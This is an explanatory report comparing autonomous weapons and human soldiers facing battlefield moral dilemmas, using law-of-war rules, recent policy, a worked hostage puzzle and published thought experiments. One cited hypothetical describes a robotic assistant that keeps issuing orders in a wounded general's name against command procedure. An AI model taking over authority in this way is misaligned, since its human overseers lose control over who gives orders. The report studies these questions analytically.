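# Are moral dilemmas harder for military robots than for human soldiers? The role of situational awareness

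## Autonomous weapons, the rules soldiers follow, and the question

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Simple ones have existed for decades. Philosophers, lawyers and officers have long argued about whether more capable ones could handle the moral choices that soldiers face in battle. Much of the argument relies on invented cases, such as a puzzle with several groups of hostages and too few bullets to save them all. People who use these cases usually conclude that armies should not build such a robot because it could not solve them. But a human soldier may fail to solve the same case for the same reason. If so, the case shows how hard moral choices in war can be, and is no particular objection to machines.

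### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Much of the debate borrows its wording from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version had said "human operator". "Engage" means attack. Most of the disputes are about "select", which means deciding what to attack, such as one truck rather than another.

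With a remotely piloted drone, a human crew, which may be on another continent, watches the video, picks the target and releases the missile. A fire-and-forget missile is a little closer to being autonomous, because it steers itself after a soldier aims the launcher at a tank, locks on and fires. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classes such missiles as "semi-autonomous" because a person chose the tank. If the same soldier instead sends a drone over a valley with software that recognises tanks and permission to attack any it finds, nobody has chosen the particular tank it hits, so the drone is an autonomous weapon.

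These differences are usually described as having a human "in the loop" (who selects each target or target group), "on the loop" (who watches and can halt an attack) or "out of the loop". The Pentagon counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, since it can attack without anyone's approval. When people are out of the loop, whoever activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. A human still makes a decision, but earlier, and about a type of target and an area of ground.

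A weapon can be autonomous without much intelligence. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds enemy radars by their emissions and dives on them, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* judges it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's own test. A working radar is a very easy target because it broadcasts its position and looks nothing like a civilian. The hard moral cases arise when the targets are people or have people near them.

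The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear in places. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent after such a formation, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It's unclear whether the drones may then hunt single tanks across the area, and if they may, it is hard to say that a person selected what they hit. Policy blurs the line further. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but in 2023 its chief executive described operators making the final call on each target. Changing the drone's standing instructions would move it from one class to the other.

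### The rules that already bind the soldier

Rules limit which targets soldiers can choose, and a comparison with robots is fair only if the robots are held to the same rules. Most of these rules come from international humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, which already applies to autonomous weapons, even without a special treaty.

*Distinction* is the rule that soldiers may aim attacks only at combatants and military objects. A machine-gunner may fire on troops unloading shells from a lorry, but not on the baker across the street. If the baker picks up a rifle and joins the fighting, the baker loses protection from attack, but only while taking part, which is one reason the rule is hard to apply.

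*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. A pilot may bomb a large ammunition depot knowing that a civilian night watchman might die, but may not flatten an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof. Because the rule concerns expected harm and advantage, it depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee at the time, not on what happened later. The law has no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gain, and experienced officers disagree about many cases that fall between these two examples.

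*Precautions in attack* are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians. For example, an artillery officer might send a drone for a second look at a farmhouse, then hold fire until the market beside it has closed. The attacker must also call off an attack when it becomes plain that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians will be excessive. This duty is simple to describe for a soldier with a finger on the trigger. But if an operator launched a weapon an hour ago, either the weapon must detect the change itself or someone must be able to communicate with it. The Defense Department's directive partly addresses this by requiring a system that cannot finish an attack as its commander intended to either break off or get more input from an operator. If communications are jammed, breaking off may be the only option.

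*Rules of engagement* are a military's directives on when its troops may use force. They are often stricter than the law of war and can change from one mission to the next. For example, a patrol that sees an enemy fighter with a rifle on a rooftop may have orders to hold fire in that district until someone fires at them, even though the law of war would allow them to shoot.

These rules require different kinds of judgment. Following a rule of engagement about who fired first is mostly a matter of getting a fact right. Judging proportionality requires a comparison that no instrument can measure, and before the latest round of treaty talks the UN human rights office questioned whether machines could make such assessments. The worry is reasonable, but people have no such instrument either, so it counts against robots in particular only if people judge proportionality noticeably better.

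### Two meanings of "dilemma"

A soldier can follow all of these rules and still face a terrible choice. People call such choices moral dilemmas, and they use the phrase in two senses that have quite different implications for machines.

In the strict sense, a moral dilemma is a situation in which every available action wrongs or fails someone. For example, an officer promises in good faith to protect two villages, then loses half her platoon and can defend only one. Whichever village she leaves, she breaks her word to people who stayed in their homes because of it. More information would not let her keep both promises, even if she knew the position of every enemy soldier within fifty miles.

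Philosophers disagree about whether strict dilemmas exist. In the argument against them, the officer ought to defend village A and ought to defend village B. If she ought to do each, then presumably she ought to do both, and if she ought to do both, she must be able to, since it makes no sense to demand the impossible. But she can't do both, so either one of the obligations isn't real or one of the two linking principles is false. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, writing in 1965, rejected the step from "each" to "both", which leaves room for real dilemmas. Others keep both principles and conclude that the officer has a single duty, perhaps to defend the larger village, or to defend one of the two if nothing separates them. On that view she may feel awful about the village she left, but she has not wronged it. On either view, better sensors and a faster processor wouldn't spare her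 the choice.

In the loose sense, a dilemma is a case where a right option exists but is hard to find. Suppose a soldier sees a man digging beside a road at dusk. If the man is burying a bomb, the soldier may shoot; if he is clearing a drain, shooting him would kill a civilian. There is a right answer, but the soldier has bad light and only a few seconds to find it. Many of the cases critics pose for robots are of this kind, or mix the two kinds, which is why it matters so much to have situational awareness, the grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. But sometimes the agent has the facts and the difficulty is in weighing them, as with a proportionality judgement in the wide middle band between clear cases.

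### Where things stand in late 2026

In the war in Ukraine, a person still chooses the target for most attack drones, but "target lock" has spread. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* explains that the operator marks a target on the screen, and the drone can then finish the attack even if jamming cuts the link. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* reports that one such drone, the Bumblebee, has flown more than 1,000 combat missions by its maker's count, though drones under full human control still cause most of the casualties. By the Pentagon's definitions, drones with target lock are fire-and-forget weapons. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a further step, in which operators guide a drone to an area where it searches for and identifies the target itself. Ukrainian intelligence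 has also described a Russian drone, the V2U, that reportedly can find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. Weapons used in that way would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. It is hard to tell from outside how often this happens, since footage of a strike doesn't show who or what picked the target.

US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. Under the 2023 directive, most new ones need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. All must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service (2026) states that this does not require a human in the loop. A commander can satisfy the requirement by studying the area and deciding to launch. All of this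 predates President Trump's June 2026 order for an updated directive, reported in Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. The Pentagon seems to be moving toward greater autonomy. Under targeting doctrine it approved in April, AI is expected to initiate actions while humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

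No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on one. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against it as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. A month later, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 agreement that covers mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva and agreed to a weaker step. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that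 Russia dragged out the talks and the United States did not support binding rules.

### Swapping the soldier for a robot

Suppose a guard is standing at a checkpoint at night when a car comes up the road too fast and doesn't slow down for the warning light. The driver may be a bomber, or drunk, or a frightened father with a child in the back. If an autonomous gun replaced the guard, but the car, the darkness, the law, the rules of engagement and the few seconds in which to act stayed the same, what would become harder, what would become easier, and what would merely be different?

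Deciding whether to fire at a fast car seems harder in some ways for an autonomous gun than for a human guard, and easier in others. The gun may be worse at telling panic from intent, which would make the case harder. But it has no life to lose, so its owners could have it wait longer before firing than they could fairly ask of a nineteen-year-old guard, which would make the case easier. Someone also settled the gun's response months ago, whereas the guard decides tonight. Whether that difference makes the dilemma harder needs an argument. So does the claim that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing by the gun, which critics call the responsibility gap.

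Comparisons between military robots and human soldiers are easily biased. A critic can compare today's clumsy software with a calm, well-rested and decent soldier, while an enthusiast can compare a flawless imaginary machine with a tired and vengeful one. A less obvious bias arises when the scenario changes along with the agent, so that the robot has to act on less information than the soldier had, and the worse result is then attributed to its being a robot.

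"Harder" here refers to the outcome, since the gun experiences no difficulty in deciding. A case is harder for the robot if the robot is less likely than the soldier to do the right thing, or if replacing the soldier with the robot leaves no right thing to do where the soldier had one. By that standard, the answer matters to the driver of the speeding car.

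## A hostage puzzle and the separate difficulties in it

The guard at the checkpoint has a few seconds to deal with one car, which makes it hard to say exactly where the difficulty lies. A case with made-up numbers is less realistic but easier to analyze, because we can change a single number and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose hostages are held in three rooms, with one armed man in each. There are five hostages in the first room, three in the second and two in the third. An agent, who could be a soldier or a robot, has two rounds left. Each round stops one gunman, and any gunman the agent doesn't stop will kill all his hostages. The armed man in the room of five is a real gunman with probability p. Otherwise he is a sixth hostage whom the gang has forced to stand there holding an empty gun, and nobody in that room is in danger. A commander may have said that he is a gunman, but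 the commander could be wrong. For now, p includes that doubt.

The agent has three ways to use both rounds.

| Rooms the agent fires into | Innocent deaths if the man is a gunman | Innocent deaths if he is a hostage | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five and three | 2 | 3 | 2 + (1 − p) |
| Three and two | 5 | 0 | 5p |
| Five and two | 3 | 4 | 3 + (1 − p) |

If the agent fires into the rooms of five and three, the two people in the last room are certain to die, and there is a 1 − p chance that it also kills an innocent man. Firing into the rooms of three and two loses no lives if the man is harmless and five if he isn't. The plan in the bottom row always loses one more life than the plan in the top row, so the agent can rule it out.

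The two remaining plans are equally bad when 2 + (1 − p) = 5p, which gives p = 0.5. If the man is probably a gunman, the agent should shoot him. At p = 0.8, for instance, shooting him results in 2.2 expected deaths and leaving him alone results in 4. At p = 0.2, the figures are 2.8 and 1, so the agent should leave him alone.

This treats all deaths as equally bad. Many people think it is worse to kill an innocent person than to fail to save one, so let w be how many times worse. The first plan now costs 2 + w(1 − p), the second still costs 5p, and they are equal when

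p = (2 + w)/(5 + w).

With w = 1, the threshold is 0.5 again. With w = 5, it is 0.7, so the agent needs to be considerably surer before shooting. If w = 0, meaning that shooting the innocent man doesn't matter at all, the threshold is still 0.4, because a round fired into the room of five can't be used to save the two people in the last room.

### What better information would change

Suppose p = 0.5 and w = 1, so that either plan results in 2.5 expected deaths. Now suppose the agent learns before firing whether the man is a gunman or a hostage. If he is a gunman, the agent fires into the rooms of five and three, and two people die. If he is a hostage, the agent fires into the other two rooms and nobody dies. The two possibilities are equally likely, so the expected number of deaths is 1.0, which is 1.5 fewer than without the information.

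That is the most that information can save in this puzzle when w = 1. At p = 0.9 the agent would shoot the man anyway, and finding out for certain only cuts expected deaths from 2.1 to 1.8. Information is worth most near the threshold, where it is most likely to correct a mistake. It is also worth more to someone with a higher w, who considers shooting the wrong man a worse outcome.

Looking takes time, so suppose that pausing to check carries some risk that the gunmen all start killing before the agent fires. If they did, the expected number of deaths at p = 0.5 would be 7.5, made up of the five people in the two smaller rooms plus an even chance of losing the other five. The pause is still worthwhile if the risk is below about 23 percent, but above that the agent does better to act without checking.

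All of this belongs to the *difficulty of knowing*, the part of a hard case that would disappear if the agent had all the relevant facts. The *difficulty of choosing* is the part that would remain. Suppose two soldiers have the same understanding of the situation in the building and agree that p is 0.6. The one with w = 1 shoots the man, and the one with w = 5 doesn't. A camera wouldn't resolve their disagreement, but it might make it irrelevant tonight by moving p close to 0 or 1. The agent can use information to learn which side of the threshold the case is on, but needs moral theory to decide where the threshold lies.

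The shortage of ammunition is a separate difficulty. If the man is a gunman, two people die even when the agent knows everything and has the right value of w, whatever that is. A third round would save them. Philosophers who disagree about strict dilemmas would disagree about whether the agent has *wronged* these two people, but nobody thinks the agent could have done better.

Philosophers make a similar but not identical distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* classes strict dilemmas as "ontological" conflicts and contrasts them with "epistemic" ones, in which one duty outweighs the other but the agent can't tell which. An agent who knows every fact about the building but is unsure about w has an epistemic conflict in this sense, since there may be a right value that the agent hasn't found. In this report, that agent's difficulty counts as one of choosing,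 because more facts about the building wouldn't help.

Real cases are often hard to sort. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who wanted to join the Free French forces after the Germans killed his brother, but whose mother depended on him. The encyclopedia says some readers think the student's only problem is that he doesn't know whether he would make any difference to the war, while others think the two duties would be equally weighty even if he knew. The first group thinks he is missing a p, and the second thinks he is missing a w.

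### What the count leaves out

No term in these formulas specifies whether the agent is a robot or a human. Poor eyesight might worsen either one's estimate of p. Anderson (2007) reached a similar view by different reasoning in notes for an essay on battlefield robots. Anderson saw hard problems of translation in trying to program a robot to act as an ideal soldier would, but no new ethical questions.

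But the puzzle leaves out the risk to the agent's own life, which does depend on the agent. Opinio Juris' *The Ethically Ideal Autonomous Battlefield Robot as Ethically Ideal Human Soldier* (2008) asks whether a robot should put any value on preserving itself when doing so would lose civilian lives. Suppose a sniper covers the doorway to the room of five, so that anyone who goes there runs an extra 30 percent risk of being killed. A soldier who counts his own life like any other adds 0.3 expected deaths to that plan, and with w = 1 his threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The robot's stays at 0.5, which makes it slightly readier to attempt the rescue.

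Some people make a more basic objection and reject this kind of arithmetic altogether. Yeshiva.co's *Ask the Rabbi* recounts a case from Israel's war in Lebanon, when a building collapsed in Sidon and trapped dozens of soldiers. Most were at the bottom of the rubble, and moving the concrete to reach them would have killed the few near the top. Rabbi Shaul Yisraeli ruled that driving a bulldozer through the upper level would be murder. The principle behind the ruling is that one may not kill one person to save another. This differs from having a large w, because with w = 5, or even w = 50, some number of soldiers at the bottom would justify the bulldozer.

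Such a rule is difficult to apply to the hostage puzzle. As w grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, so the agent could shoot the man only when certain that he was a gunman. Soldiers are never quite certain, so on that reading they could hardly shoot at anyone. A defender of the rule would presumably reply that it forbids *knowingly* killing the innocent, as in Sidon, but allows some risk of killing them. That seems right, but the defender then has to say how much risk is too much, and the answer will be a threshold for p.

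Expected deaths are also a crude summary of what is at stake. By that measure, a certain loss of two lives equals a 40 percent chance of losing five, but a cautious commander might care more about avoiding the worst case. Some people would draw lots between the rooms, because the two hostages in the last room have as strong a claim to rescue as anyone else. The count also leaves out effects beyond the building. If the trick with the empty gun works, the gang will probably use it again. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) lists human shields and weapons hidden in hospitals among the ways an enemy can exploit an army's moral standards.

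### Published puzzles, taken apart

*Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues, 2018) describes the closest published case to the hostage puzzle. A military drone has found a known terrorist who will soon kill twelve innocent people in a suicide attack. The drone can kill him first, but firing now would also hit four civilians nearby. If those four would die, and killing is w times as bad as letting die, then firing is as bad as letting 4w people die, while waiting lets twelve die. The two options are equally bad at w = 3. Someone who thinks killing is five times as bad as letting die should therefore hold fire, and someone who thinks they are equally bad should shoot. If those are the only options and the facts are certain, the only difficulty is choosing between them.

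Kasenberg and colleagues doubt that those are the only options. The drone might be able to lure the man away from the bystanders, or find a different angle of attack. They call a case like this a *quasi-dilemma*, meaning that every course of action the agent can think of breaks some moral requirement, but the agent doesn't know whether a better one exists. There may be too many possible plans to check them all, or the agent may lack a fact, such as whether the man can be lured away. They advise that the agent keep searching for as long as time allows, but stop early enough to carry out the least bad plan found so far. Software that only decides between firing and not firing would never find a third option, and neither would a soldier who decided too soon that there were only two.

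#### The robot medic

In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research began funding a university programme on moral reasoning in robots. Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics* put the cost at $7.5 million. RPI's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) announced the programme with a puzzle. An unarmed robot medic has orders to take urgently needed medication to a field hospital, and on the way it meets a Marine with a broken thighbone. It must decide whether to stop. If it does, it finds that he may bleed to death internally unless it applies traction to his leg, and it must then decide whether it may do so even though this will cause him intense pain.

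Whether to stop depends mostly on missing facts, such as how many patients are waiting for the medication, how long they can last, and whether anyone else can reach the Marine. Knowing these might make the choice obvious. But if the Marine and a patient at the hospital will each die without the robot, the difficulty is scarcity, because one medic can't be in both places.

The question about traction is barely a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a close parallel, in which an army medic must amputate a soldier's leg to save his life but doesn't have enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain, but she has no reason to think she has done wrong. The robot's case is the same if its diagnosis is correct, and if the Marine is conscious, the robot can ask him.

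Another puzzle from the same programme is about scarcity alone. A robot must help all injured soldiers, but there are two of them and it has only one health pack. RAIR Lab, the Rensselaer group that worked on the case, was mainly concerned that the robot might freeze. In an earlier demonstration by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, a robot with a very simple ethical program had to choose which of two humans to save, wavered between them, and let both die. The Rensselaer robot, which existed only in a simulation, detected the conflict and looked for a solution, such as dividing the pack in half. If it found none, it picked a soldier anyway.

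Freezing is a serious failure. In the hostage puzzle, an agent that fires neither round at p = 0.5 loses 7.5 people on average, three times as many as under either of the sensible plans. But freezing has little to do with moral difficulty. If the two soldiers have equal claims, like the officer's two villages when there is no reason to prefer one, the robot just needs a way to break ties.

#### The man who jumped

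Major David Bigelow wrote two scenarios for Armed Forces Journal's *Fast forward to the robot dilemma* (2007). In one, set in Mogadishu in 2025, attackers ambush an Australian patrol in a market. One of the patrol's robots has a clear shot at an identified gunman, but a civilian moves into the way just as it fires and is killed. Video of the killing spreads, and people around the world demand a ban. The robot's recordings later show that the dead man had crouched below its gun and shifted from side to side as it moved, then leapt head first into the bullets. The attackers had aimed away from him, apparently so that only the robot's rounds could hit him. UN investigators conclude that he killed himself to influence the war.

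The only difficulty here was predicting the leap. If the robot had foreseen it, it clearly should have held its fire or moved. A rifleman in the same position would almost certainly have fired the same shot. But using a robot changed the propaganda value of the death. The attackers were willing to sacrifice a man's life for a video of a machine killing a civilian, and might not have been if the video showed a frightened young soldier doing it.

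In Bigelow's other scenario, a general is badly wounded at a turning point in a battle in Colombia in 2036, and his robotic assistant keeps issuing orders in his name. The allies win. Investigators find that the robot broke the procedure for passing on command but stayed within the general's standing guidance, and that a human who did the same would have been in a similarly unclear position. The puzzle is about who had the authority to give orders when the two sets of instructions conflicted, and it does not involve p or w.

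#### A city full of hostages

*Preventing Another Mosul* examines the largest of these cases, a real battle in 2016–17 in which Iraqi forces and their allies retook Mosul from the Islamic State, which was killing civilians who tried to leave. The first assaults relied on infantry and spared more civilians, but the elite troops who led them may have lost more than half their strength. The attackers then turned to bombs and artillery. The chapter takes about ten thousand as the best estimate of civilians killed, along with fourteen hundred Iraqi troops.

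Such a "hostage siege" can arise when the defender cares little for the inhabitants but the attacker does care, the defender doesn't fear punishment for war crimes, the inhabitants can't resist, and nobody has the authority to make the defender surrender. The attacker must then either kill many of the people it came to free or leave them to their captors. In what the chapter calls the soft form of the dilemma, the expected civilian deaths are terrible but proportionate, so attacking is tragic but right. In the hard form, they would be disproportionate, so the attacker has to give up the city, which allows anyone with a few thousand fighters and no scruples to stay in power through the threat of a massacre.

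Every part of the hostage puzzle reappears here on a larger scale. Nobody knew exactly where the civilians were, and even afterwards the death toll was uncertain. The Iraqi prime minister put it at 1,260 and Kurdish intelligence put it at 40,000. A commander who knew where every family was would still have had to decide how to weigh people killed by the army's shells against people left under the Islamic State. There also weren't enough infantry to take the city house by house.

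*Preventing Another Mosul* argues that comparing how many people each side killed can't settle the weighing, because the Islamic State had trapped the civilians in Mosul and so bore responsibility even for those killed by the attackers' bombs. The attackers still had to spare as many civilians as they could, just as police storming a building can't shoot carelessly just because the hostage-taker created the danger.

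The chapter proposes sending in large numbers of unmanned weapons, some of them autonomous if jamming makes remote control impossible. They could clear buildings with small arms, as the infantry did at first, without the losses that made the infantry stop. In terms of the puzzle, this is an attempt to supply the third round. It might work, but only if the machines can fight their way through rubble and tell a family from a squad. The chapter argues that even a robot that couldn't do so would be better than a 500-pound bomb because it would leave the building standing, but the people inside might not be much safer.

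### Whether invented cases prove anything

Armies use puzzles like these to train people. In the Government of Canada's *Scenario*, a "shoot or don't shoot" exercise for groups of four to fifteen, each participant plays a peacekeeper covering a partner who is photographing evidence of an atrocity. A jeep carrying four armed police officers speeds past and stops about fifty metres away, and one officer gets out and takes his rifle off his shoulder. The trainees can argue about it in a classroom, where a mistake harms no one. Under the Navy's programme, robots were similarly to face dilemmas, make decisions and explain them in ways that people would accept.

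Puzzles can also refute sweeping claims. A single counterexample, however far-fetched, disproves the claim that a well-programmed weapon will always find the right action. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) uses this argument to defend its own artificial cases, which rest on the limits of what any program can compute. But such a counterexample doesn't show how often these cases come up.

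Critics usually complain that nobody is ever in the position these puzzles describe. In a dialogue on the blog Conscious Entities, one speaker says that a driver never knows he is bound to kill either three bankers or twenty orphans, and simply keeps trying to avoid hitting anyone. The speaker adds that war is also a matter of probabilities. Kasenberg and colleagues think that critics who call such cases unrealistic often misread their purpose, because the cases are deliberately contrived to bring out particular features of moral judgement that a realistic story would obscure with detail.

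The complaint is fair against puzzles that stipulate certainty, but adding probabilities fixes them, and the hostage puzzle already includes one. Including a probability doesn't make the moral problem purely practical, because the agent still needs a value for w before the probability can decide the answer. It does show that carrying an answer from a puzzle to a battlefield is risky. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* notes that small changes in context can have large effects on the moral assessment, and in the hostage puzzle, raising p from 0.45 to 0.55 is enough to reverse the answer.

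A subtler version of the complaint concerns people's reactions to these cases, which philosophers often treat as evidence about morality. A commenter in a LessWrong *Open Thread* (2010) discussed the case in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push a man in front of it. The commenter thought people can't tell whether they are recoiling from the act or from the story, because it is so implausible that pushing him would be the only way.

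We can use the hostage puzzle to estimate how misleading this could be. Suppose an interviewer tells someone that p is 0.6, and she refuses to shoot the man in the room of five. An interviewer who takes her answer at face value will conclude that her threshold is above 0.6, which means that she counts killing as more than two and a half times as bad as letting die. But she may not have believed the 0.6. If she thought the chance was about 0.45, she would refuse even if she counted the two as equally bad. An interviewer who wants to learn her w should also ask what she thinks p is.

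## The argument that robot and soldier face the same dilemma

In the hostage puzzle, the right answer depended on who the agent was only through the risk to the agent's own life. Defenders of autonomous weapons make a more general claim, the *parity argument*: a dilemma posed for a robot is no harder than the same dilemma posed for a human, so it is no special objection to robots. The argument has three premises:

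1. The robot has the same options as a soldier in its place.
2. The same standard applies to whichever of them acts.
3. If people can't agree on the right act, the robot's choice is no worse than a person's would be.

If these claims are true, any hard case a critic invents is a problem for anyone who carries a weapon, human or robot. That wouldn't show that armies should build such robots. Someone could accept the argument and still want a ban because terrorists might buy cheap killer drones, or because a president who lost an election could order a robot army to keep him in office. The argument also assumes that the robot knows as much as the soldier, which often won't be true.

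### Soldiers as followers of procedure

In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017), Kyle Bogosian draws on his service in a field artillery unit to argue that soldiers learn to fight as a mechanical procedure. Philosophers, he says, wrongly imagine a soldier who thinks through each killing and concludes that it is justified. Real soldiers memorise their rules of engagement, which he calls an algorithm for when they may use deadly force, and follow lawful orders. Infantry often fire at a position to keep the enemy under cover, without aiming at anyone in particular.

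Artillery is even more impersonal. An officer in the field spots an enemy position, perhaps with help from intelligence that other people analysed, and requests fire. A fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops and passes the firing angle to the gun crews, who shoot. No one person considers whether the killing is moral. If the shells kill the wrong people, the army often blames a commander whose procedures were bad, and Bogosian thinks it could blame a programmer in the same way. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh makes the related claim that law in its most complete form is itself an algorithm.

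Bogosian's description seems right, but it leaves room for human judgment. The observer can cancel the request if a school bus pulls up beside the target. Someone at the fire direction centre may remember driving past a clinic at those coordinates that isn't on the map. Each person does part of the thinking, and whoever wrote the procedures did some of it in advance. An automated system could include the same checks, but only if its designers thought of them, and few would think of an unmapped clinic.

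Another argument for parity is that the moral decision comes before the shot. In a LessWrong thread, *[LINKS] Killer Robots and Theories of Truth* (2013), readers discussed restrictions on killer robots proposed by the blog Conscious Entities. One was that armies shouldn't use them in unpredictable circumstances, or where a mission may call for background understanding. A commenter asked why that wouldn't apply equally to machine guns. Someone answered that a human holds the machine gun and can make better ethical decisions than a robot. The reply was that tense soldiers have killed many innocent people by reacting to a movement in the corner of an eye, without making any ethical decision. On this view, if anyone made an ethical decision, it was whoever sent the soldier there with that weapon and training. The commenter saw little difference between a killer robot and a minefield, except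 that the robot moves around.

This is a good description of a guard who fires because a car backfires, but a less good one of a guard who takes four seconds to decide. An officer who posts a human at the checkpoint leaves part of the decision to someone who will see the car, whereas one who posts an autonomous gun has to rely on what its designers and commanders settled beforehand. The decision to deploy the gun therefore has to cover more. Making the moral decision earlier doesn't make it easier, and may make it harder, since nobody has seen the car yet. Minefields are also an awkward precedent, since most countries have joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, largely because mines can't distinguish a soldier from a child.

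### A machine with no life to lose

The premise that a robot has the same options as a soldier is often false, because an army can accept the loss of a robot. Suppose a soldier in a ruined street sees a figure in a doorway holding something long. There is a 70 percent chance that the figure is a fighter with a rifle and a 30 percent chance that he is a civilian with a length of pipe. If the soldier shoots at once, the expected number of innocent deaths is 0.3. If the soldier waits to be sure and the man is a fighter, the fighter has an even chance of killing him first, so waiting gives the soldier a 35 percent chance of dying, or 0.35 expected deaths. A soldier who gives his own life the same weight as anyone else's will therefore shoot, though the difference is small.

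A robot alone in that street can wait without risking anyone's life. It can walk up to the doorway or let the man fire first, which would settle the question. Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gives this as his first reason for thinking robots could behave better than soldiers. Nathan Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, adds that a robot can move closer to find out whether a boy is holding a gun or a toy, which nobody can reasonably expect of a soldier. Losing the robot would still cost money that might have helped people elsewhere, and an army may not want the enemy to capture it. Wood thinks neither consideration is likely to outweigh a human life.

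The robot loses this advantage when it is protecting people. If a squad is sheltering behind it and a fighter in the doorway would have an even chance of killing one of them before the robot could respond, the expected number of deaths from waiting is again 0.35. Similarly, an autonomous gun at a checkpoint can let a suspicious car come much closer if the road behind the gun is empty than if a barracks is there.

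People disagree about how much weight soldiers may give their own lives. Kenneth Anderson's 2008 post for Opinio Juris raised the issue by asking how a robot should value itself. Soldiers and robots both have value as *materiel*, meaning resources for winning the war, and armies are often willing to lose many soldiers to protect a vital piece of equipment. But a soldier also has value as a human being, and Anderson asked whether this value can count against the lives of civilians. It is usually hard to tell whether commanders are counting it, since losing soldiers also weakens the army. He therefore considered cases like the Kosovo war, where one side arguably had so large an advantage that a few more losses would hardly have affected the outcome. A commander in such a war who exposes civilians to extra danger to protect his own soldiers must be valuing those soldiers as human beings.

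Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets out the proportionality rule, mentions only military advantage as something to weigh against harm to civilians. Anderson recalled a brief conversation in which the philosopher Michael Walzer said he didn't see how the distinction between combatants and civilians could survive if people ever weighed the two simply as lives. A reader of the post mostly agreed with Walzer, but observed that in practice whole societies value enemy civilians above enemy soldiers but not above their own soldiers.

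If Walzer is right, the soldier in the ruined street shouldn't count the 0.35, except to the extent that the army needs him. An ideal soldier would then wait, just as the robot does. On this view the robot has no option that the soldier lacks, and is only more likely to wait, as the soldier should anyway. But few people would blame the soldier for shooting, and an army that demanded such restraint would have trouble finding recruits.

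### Whether such a machine may kill at all

For the sake of argument, Wood accepts the enthusiasts' claims that robots aim better than any soldier, think faster and are expendable. An army fights to put enemy soldiers out of action, and a shattered knee is enough to do that. If a robot can reliably hit the knee, its army gains little by having it aim at the heart. Additional Protocol I forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", so Wood concludes that designing the robot to kill would be wrong and probably illegal. On this argument, the justification for letting a robot kill weakens as the robot improves. He quotes the engineer John Canning, whose "dream machine" would take an enemy's rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces.

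If Wood is right, parity fails for a reason that neither side of the debate usually considers. The robot and the soldier must both avoid unnecessary harm, but less harm is necessary for the robot. The soldier in the street may shoot to kill, because someone who aims at a leg in a gunfight is likely to miss and then be killed, whereas the robot might have to aim at the leg.

The most serious objection is that robots built only to wound might win fewer fights. Wood admits that he has no direct answer if this is true, but he puts the burden of proof on the army, because the same treaty requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. Another difficulty is that wounded people can keep fighting. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the law allows attacks on a wounded enemy who fights on, until he surrenders or can no longer defend himself.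 His fire can endanger a medic walking behind an armoured robot, even if the robot itself is safe.

Explosive weapons are harder to fit into Wood's argument, because an anti-tank missile cannot be aimed at a person's knee to avoid killing them. He proposes that an autonomous aircraft ask a human before using lethal force, and that the human could give blanket permission if the fight is likely to move too fast for individual requests. But a commander who activates an ordinary autonomous weapon is already giving much the same permission, so this exception seems to allow most of what Wood wanted to rule out.

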